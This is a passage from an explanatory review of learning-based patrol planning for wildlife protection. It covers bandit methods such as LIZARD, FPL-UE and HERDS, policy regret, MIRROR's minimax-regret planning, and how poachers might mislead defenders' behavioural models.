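Clustered poaching would produce the same result. Suppose the price of bushmeat rises and people from one village set snares across a whole valley for six months. Rangers find some of the snares in the first three months and others, a cell or two away, in the next three. Earlier finds then predict later finds nearby, even if no poacher moved because of a patrol. Each cell's attractiveness accounts for valleys that always have poaching, but not for a temporary wave.

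The widest block has the largest weight, which fits clustering slightly better than it fits poachers moving to avoid patrols. Poachers avoiding a patrolled cell would presumably go somewhere close, so the effect should be strongest among immediate neighbours. A count over 48 surrounding cells is a better guide to the level of poaching in the district than a count over eight.

The positive weights are also weak evidence against SHARP's similarity rule. Neighbouring cells usually have similar animals and terrain, so if poachers who lost snares in one place avoided similar places, detections in one cell should be followed by less poaching in its neighbours, not more. The evidence is weak because a wave of poaching could hide such an effect.

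The uncertainty affects other conservation decisions too. Dillon, Possingham and Holden (2025), in *Expand or better manage protected areas*, modelled whether money is better spent on enlarging a reserve or on removing snares. They assumed that poachers operate within a fixed distance of the edge, and describe the case where poachers, animals and managers respond to one another as an important open problem. If patrols at the edge drive poachers further in, the core of a large reserve may be less safe than the model assumes.

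A randomised trial could measure both deterrence and displacement. Park managers could pair similar cells, toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets extra patrols for three months, and then have rangers clear old snares from both cells and their neighbours. Over the next three months, rangers would search all these cells equally. Fewer new snares in the cells that had extra patrols than in their partners would show deterrence, and more in the cells around them than in those around their partners would show displacement. The two cells in each pair would need to be far enough apart that poachers leaving one didn't move to the other.

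It would be harder to find out whether the poachers were reacting to lost snares or to other signs of rangers, such as footprints and talk in the village. For the clearest comparison, rangers would have to leave in place some of the snares they found, which no park should agree to.

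## Planning when the attacker's way of learning is unknown

Park managers who cannot find out what poachers are reacting to can still see which patrols find snares. Some planning methods use little more than that. Others make one modest assumption, such as that patrols deter poachers or that poachers eventually stop repeating choices that turn out badly. Researchers usually judge these methods by regret, which is how much worse the defender did than some benchmark strategy would have.

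### Learning from what patrols find

Bandit methods, named after slot machines, treat each patrol plan as a machine with an unknown average payout. The defender has to divide its time between using the plan that has worked best so far and trying others. *Learning and Planning Under Uncertainty for Green Security* warns that traditional bandit methods sacrifice short-term results for long-term ones. In a park, poor short-term results mean that animals are killed and trees are felled.

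LIZARD, an algorithm that Lily Xu and her co-authors published in 2021, reduces the number of patrols needed to learn which plans work in parks with few records. It tracks the payoff of each cell separately, so one patrol provides information about every plan that shares a cell with it. It also assumes that similar cells with similar patrol effort have similar payoffs.

Suppose rangers know that a patrol finds snares in one cell at most 20% of the time, and that the chance in a similar cell can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The chance in the second cell is then at most 30%, even if nobody has patrolled it. If the chance in a third cell is at least 40%, the rangers don't need to explore the second. Unlike SHARP's nearest-neighbour rule, this smoothness limit loosens as cells become less similar, so a cell very unlike those already patrolled remains worth exploring.

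LIZARD is a no-regret method, meaning its average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. It also did better than other methods in the short term. But Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* that this approach assumes a stochastic attacker, one who behaves randomly but does not react to patrols. If poachers move after losing their snares, old finds can lead patrols to the wrong cells.

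FPL-UE, from 2016, drops that assumption. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of attacks, as long as attackers don't know the defender's current random draw. The name stands for "follow the perturbed leader with uniform exploration", and each round works like this:

1. With a small probability γ, the defender explores, using a random plan from a list that covers every target.
2. Otherwise, the defender adds a random number to each target's estimated value and guards the targets with the highest totals.
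3. The defender updates the estimates for the targets it guarded.

In step 3, the defender divides the value of what it finds at a target by the probability of guarding that target. If guards visit a cell in one round out of ten and stop an attack there, the defender counts that attack as ten, to make up for attacks the guards may have missed in the other nine rounds.

That probability has no simple formula, so a computer repeats the random choice until the target is chosen, and uses the number of repeats as the multiplier. To save time, it stops after M repeats, which undervalues rarely guarded targets. A target that the defender guards 10% of the time is valued on average at only 27% of its true value with M = 3, and at 79% with M = 15.

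### Guarding fields against elephants

*Online Learning of Strategic Defense against Ecological Adversaries under Partial Observability* (Purathekandy and Subramani, 2026) presents HERDS, which adapts FPL-UE to elephants that raid crops. Conflict between people and elephants kills about 400 people and 100 elephants a year in India, and nobody has a reliable model of how elephants choose where to leave the forest.

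In each round, FPL-UE uses all the guards either to explore or to exploit, while HERDS divides them between the two. The share that explores equals the last round's crop loss divided by the worst loss so far. If elephants destroyed 400 kg of crops last round and 800 kg in the worst round, HERDS sends three of six guards to random segments of the forest boundary and the other three to the segments with the highest perturbed estimates.

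Purathekandy and Subramani tested HERDS in a simulation based on elephant movements in southern India. The boundary had 57 segments, the defender had three to eight guards, and each game lasted 100 rounds of ten days. Some simulated elephants had no memory, while others remembered and avoided the segments where they had met guards.

The paper reports 15% to 45% less regret than with FPL-UE, although the reductions in its own results range from 14% to 76%. When there were six guards and the elephants had memory, crop loss averaged 350 kg, about 30% less than with FPL-UE.

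The lower regret seems to come from exploring and exploiting in the same round with different guards. The paper's conclusion instead attributes it to letting crop damage determine how much to explore, but in an appendix experiment, adding the same rule to FPL-UE hardly changed its final regret in most settings.

The theoretical guarantee also depends on a condition that HERDS may not meet. Regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds T if the share of guards who explore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, which is 10% for a game of 100 rounds. HERDS instead ties that share to crop damage, so if elephants keep doing half as much damage as in the worst round, half the guards keep exploring indefinitely.

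Crop damage also gives little information about where the elephants came from. HERDS divides each round's loss equally among all unguarded segments, so an open track and a steep slope are assigned the same share. It can distinguish them only through the guards' encounters with elephants.

### Regret when attackers react

For both FPL-UE and HERDS, regret is measured against the best fixed patrol, assuming that patrol would have faced the same attacks. This is a weak benchmark if attackers react to earlier patrols, because a different patrol would have led to different attacks.

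For example, a ranger guards one of a park's two gates each month, and poachers always split evenly between the gates. If she stays at the same gate as the month before, she gets to know the villagers, and only 2 poachers come. If she moves, as she does every month, 10 come.

| Patrol | Poachers who get past her each month |
|---|---|
| Moving every month | 5 |
| Always at the east gate, if the same poachers had come | 5 |
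| Always at the east gate, with poachers reacting | 1 |

The defender's ordinary regret is zero, because patrolling the east gate would have done no better against the recorded attacks. Policy regret compares her results with what would have happened if she had used the other patrol from the start and poachers had reacted to it. After the first month, her policy regret is 4 poachers a month.

Ordinary regret can also make a good patrol look bad. Suppose poachers avoid whichever area the ranger guarded last month, and take three animals from the north or one from the south when the area they attack is unguarded. A ranger who always guards the north loses one animal a month, which is the best any fixed patrol can do. Because all the recorded attacks were in the south, it looks as if guarding the south would have saved every animal, but if she moved there for good, the poachers would switch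 to the north and she would soon lose three a month.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) makes the same criticism of ordinary regret. It instead compares the defender's results with those of the best strategy the defender could have chosen, given how the attacker would respond.

Policy regret is much harder to measure, because patrol records don't show how many poachers would have come if the ranger had stayed. It can also be impossible to keep low. If one bad patrol permanently turned the villagers against the rangers, the rangers couldn't undo the damage with anything they learned later.

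A useful guarantee therefore needs some limit on attackers' memory. If poachers remember three months of patrols, the defender can keep each plan for three months and measure its results in the fourth. Testing ten plans this way would take more than three years.

### Assuming deterrence but not the poacher's preferences

MIRROR, the method from Xu and colleagues, includes attackers' reactions by simulating them. The chance of an attack in cell i depends on last round's patrols:

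P(attack) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), with s = zᵢ + β × past effort in the cell + η × past effort in neighbouring cells

Here β is negative, for deterrence, and η is positive, for displacement. The defender knows only a range that contains the cell's attractiveness zᵢ. The method could treat β as uncertain too, but the researchers fix its value within each game and vary it only between experiments.

The defender wants as many animals as possible at the end of the planning period. For any patrol policy, regret is the number of animals lost by not using the best policy for the true values of zᵢ. MIRROR looks for the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. This can lead to a different choice from Maximin, as in this invented example:

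| Policy | Animals left if poachers prefer the north | Animals left if they prefer the south | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol mostly the north | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Patrol mostly the south | 46 | 100 | 4 |

Maximin selects the north because its worst result is 50 animals, compared with 46 for the south. But the north's result is four animals better in one case and 40 worse in the other, so minimax regret selects the south.

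A real park has too many possible defender policies and values of zᵢ to list, so MIRROR starts with a few of each. It treats the problem as a game between the defender and an imaginary opponent, "nature", who picks the values that cause the most regret. MIRROR solves this small game, uses reinforcement learning to find a better reply for each side, and adds the replies to the lists. It repeats this process up to ten times. Nature's reply is harder to find because measuring regret requires a good alternative policy for each set of values, so MIRROR trains the alternative policy and adjusts the values together.

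In simulations with 25 to 100 cells, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting. The other methods included a plan for the middle of each range and a robust method designed to maximize the worst-case result. MIRROR's advantage grew with longer planning periods. Xu and colleagues measured regret against the best policy in their own lists, so the true maximum regret could be higher for all the methods.

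The deterrence in these simulations may be unrealistically strong. The default β is −5, so patrolling a cell with full effort cuts the odds of an attack there in the next round by 99%. At the yearly strength estimated from Ugandan patrol records, cutting the odds that much would take about 16 standard deviations of extra patrolling. MIRROR can protect a park when planners misjudge which cells poachers prefer, but not when they wrongly assume that patrols deter poachers.

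### Attackers who learn without regret

The defender can also assume that attackers are no-regret learners themselves. In the long run, such a poacher does almost as well on average as if he had always used the best single target. This rules out a poacher who keeps losing snares at one waterhole for years while another is unguarded. The assumption allows many ways of learning, so the defender can use it to predict almost nothing about what the poacher will do next month.

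Handina, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, study a defender who uses a machine-learned prediction against such an attacker. The prediction might be a guess at the attacker's payoffs, from which the defender can compute a Stackelberg strategy. Against some no-regret learners, the number of rounds needed to find a nearly optimal strategy grows exponentially with the number of defender actions. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the attacker reduces this to polynomial growth.

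But the defender may not know whether the prediction is accurate. Handina and colleagues proved that no method can always do nearly as well as the Stackelberg strategy when the prediction is accurate and also have no regret when it is not. Their more modest algorithm runs a no-regret method for a fixed number of rounds, then the predicted strategy for the same number. If the predicted strategy did clearly better, the defender commits to it. Otherwise, the defender tests the no-regret method again before deciding, because attackers may have changed their behaviour since the first test.

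They tested the algorithm on a simulated three-by-three park based on tracking data from African elephants. One cell holds six elephants, two cells hold one each, and the rest are empty. Good advice is to guard the six-elephant cell 68% of the time and each one-elephant cell 16% of the time. Bad advice is to guard the six-elephant cell all the time, which leaves the other two elephants unprotected. The algorithm used the good advice and abandoned the bad.

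The good advice has the same weakness as the Stackelberg plan in the two-cell park. It leaves the poacher indifferent between the three cells with elephants. With the paper's payoffs, the ranger gains an average of 2.2 points per round if the poacher picks the rich cell, but loses 0.7 if the poacher picks a poor one. Guarding the rich cell very slightly less would give the poacher a reason to go there.

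### Attackers who mislead the defender

An attacker can choose some attacks to influence what the defender learns from them. In *The Art of Manipulation*, Nguyen and Sinha (2022) study a perfectly rational attacker who pretends to be less rational. After each round, the defender refits a model to all the attacks so far and computes its best patrol against that model. The attacker makes up to 50 attacks per round and plans them all in advance, accepting some early losses in return for weaker patrols later.

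The researchers simulated 60 random games in which the defender could guard half the targets. In four-round games with 12 targets, an attacker who correctly assumed that the defender used quantal response earned 1.03 per round, compared with 0.03 without manipulation. If the defender actually used SUQR, the attacker earned 0.41. The attacker gained less per round from manipulation in eight-round games than in four-round ones, partly because attacks near the end can influence few later patrols.

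These figures probably overstate the gain from deception. In the comparison without manipulation, both sides play the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, so the defender isn't fitting a model. Some of the attacker's gain may therefore come from the defender using a wrong model, which would also happen with an honest attacker. A better comparison would pair the same learning defender with an attacker who picks the best target each round.

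Chen and colleagues show how badly a predictable defender can do. Their example has two targets and two good plans, A and B. Plan A always guards the second target, while plan B guards it two-thirds of the time and the first target the rest. In each round, an attacker strikes either one target or both. The defender's expected payoffs are:

| Plan | Attacker strikes one target | Attacker strikes both |
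|---|---|---|
| A | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.50 |

In one example, the defender always uses the plan that would have done best against past attacks. Over 13 rounds, the attacker strikes one target in three rounds and both targets in the other ten, so keeping to either plan throughout would earn 6.75. But the attacker switches to a single target just after past attacks begin to favour plan A, and returns to both once they favour plan B. The defender therefore uses the worse plan in at least 12 of the 13 rounds and earns at most 4.5, a third less than either fixed plan would. If the cycle repeats, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. A similar example with two types of attacker uses a six-round cycle.

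Drawing each day's patrol at random doesn't prevent this, because the coverages themselves are predictable. Chen and colleagues solve the problem by adding random noise to the attack record before computing the next plan, much as FPL-UE does. Expected regret then grows only with √T, even if an adversary chooses the sequence of attacks. However, their model assumes that the defender knows the attackers' payoffs and that attackers respond perfectly to the current coverage.

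Poachers would need unusual discipline and information to follow such a sequence on purpose. A seasonal rise and fall in snaring could have a similar effect by accident if its timing matched the park's updates.

### Failing on purpose against SHARP

If rangers plan patrols with SUQR, an attacker can draw them away from a good cell by attacking somewhere else. He can trick rangers who use SHARP in another way, because failed attacks lower that model's forecast for similar places. A poacher could leave a few badly hidden snares in a cell he wants to use later, let the rangers find them and wait for the patrols to move away.

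In the two-cell park, a poacher expects to earn 1.2 from an attack on the rich cell at a coverage of 0.6. If he deliberately gets caught there, he pays a fine of 2, which leaves him 3.2 worse off than he expected. If the defender then cuts the cell's coverage to 0.2, each later attack is worth 4.4, or 3.2 more than before. The first later attack makes up for the loss, and every further attack is profit. He loses even less if the rangers remove a wire snare without catching anyone.

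If a target profile has been attacked only once and the attack failed, it gets the worst possible score, which the nearest-neighbour rule can then spread to similar cells. The effect is strongest late in a study, when d has risen to 1. At that point, a record of only failures would cut the predicted odds of an attack on the corner cell in the earlier example by about 99%.

But every decoy is also recorded as an attack, so when the defender refits SHARP's weights, it makes similar cells look more appealing to poachers, which works against the decoy. Decoys also do little where many other attacks have succeeded, and one poacher would take the loss while others shared the benefit. Nguyen and Sinha include a model called SHARP in their experiments, but it has only the curve for perceived coverage and leaves out past successes and failures. Nobody seems to have tested whether failing on purpose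 would work.

In a real park, SHARP might send patrols away from good cells without any deception, because rangers' records consist mostly of failures.

The trick would be harder if the defender added five imaginary successes and five imaginary failures to each profile's record. A single decoy would then lower that profile's vulnerability to −0.09 instead of −1. A minimum coverage for rich cells would also limit what a poacher could gain.

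### Poachers made of formulas

The tests of HERDS, MIRROR and machine-learned advice all used simulated attackers, and so did the study of manipulation. Recent work with GUARD, a benchmark of realistic games for comparing game-theoretic algorithms, also used simulated attackers.

Bergerault and colleagues used GUARD to test a defender who chooses patrols to learn about a poacher's goals. They proved that if the patrol strategy never changes, the exposure problem can persist however many attacks the defender sees. Even with well-chosen patrols, the loss from imperfect knowledge shrinks no faster than 1/√K in the hardest games, where K is the number of attacks, so halving the loss takes at least four times as many attacks.

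In the GUARD test, the method matched or beat every other method tested, including some that learned from attacks against an expert's patrol. But the simulated poacher followed a form of quantal response, which the method assumes, and had no memory of earlier rounds.

Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, used GUARD's data from Lobéké National Park to study risk-averse poachers. More cautious poachers spread their attacks over more places, which changed the best patrols. The data come from a real park, but Sinha chose how cautious the poachers were. A benchmark like this can show whether an algorithm finds good patrols against a specified kind of poacher, but not whether real poachers behave that way.

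### When a behavioural model is worth its assumptions

Methods that assume little about the attacker need many rounds to perform well. In simulations, HERDS took 40 to 50 rounds to come close to its best performance and FPL-UE took 60 to 80, whereas the poaching game lasted five. With monthly patrol plans, 40 rounds would take more than three years. HERDS also begins by placing every guard at random, which would be a poor way to spend the first month in a park with few animals left.

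Theoretical guarantees have the same problem. If all attackers are of one type and each can set up to ten snares, the limit on regret that Chen and colleagues proved for their noisy planner is uninformative until round 44, because it is higher than the largest possible regret. The planner may do much better than this limit in practice.

A behavioural model is therefore most useful when the defender has only a few rounds and early losses are hard to reverse. It can learn from the first month's attacks because it assumes that animals, distance and patrols affect attackers in similar ways across the whole park. Those assumptions must still be accurate enough for the model to outperform Maximin, which needs no data and is unaffected by decoys. P-SUQR did worse than Maximin in the second round, and SHARP did only slightly better.

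The case for such a model is weaker when rounds are short and mistakes do little harm, because the defender can experiment. It is also weak when nobody knows how the attackers make decisions, as when they are elephants, or when attackers have worked out how the defender learns. A park that expects to patrol for years could start with Maximin and give a behavioural model a limited trial, as in the algorithm from Handina and colleagues. The trial should last long enough for poachers to react to the new patrols. Otherwise, the park may credit the model with catching poachers who were still responding to the old patrols.
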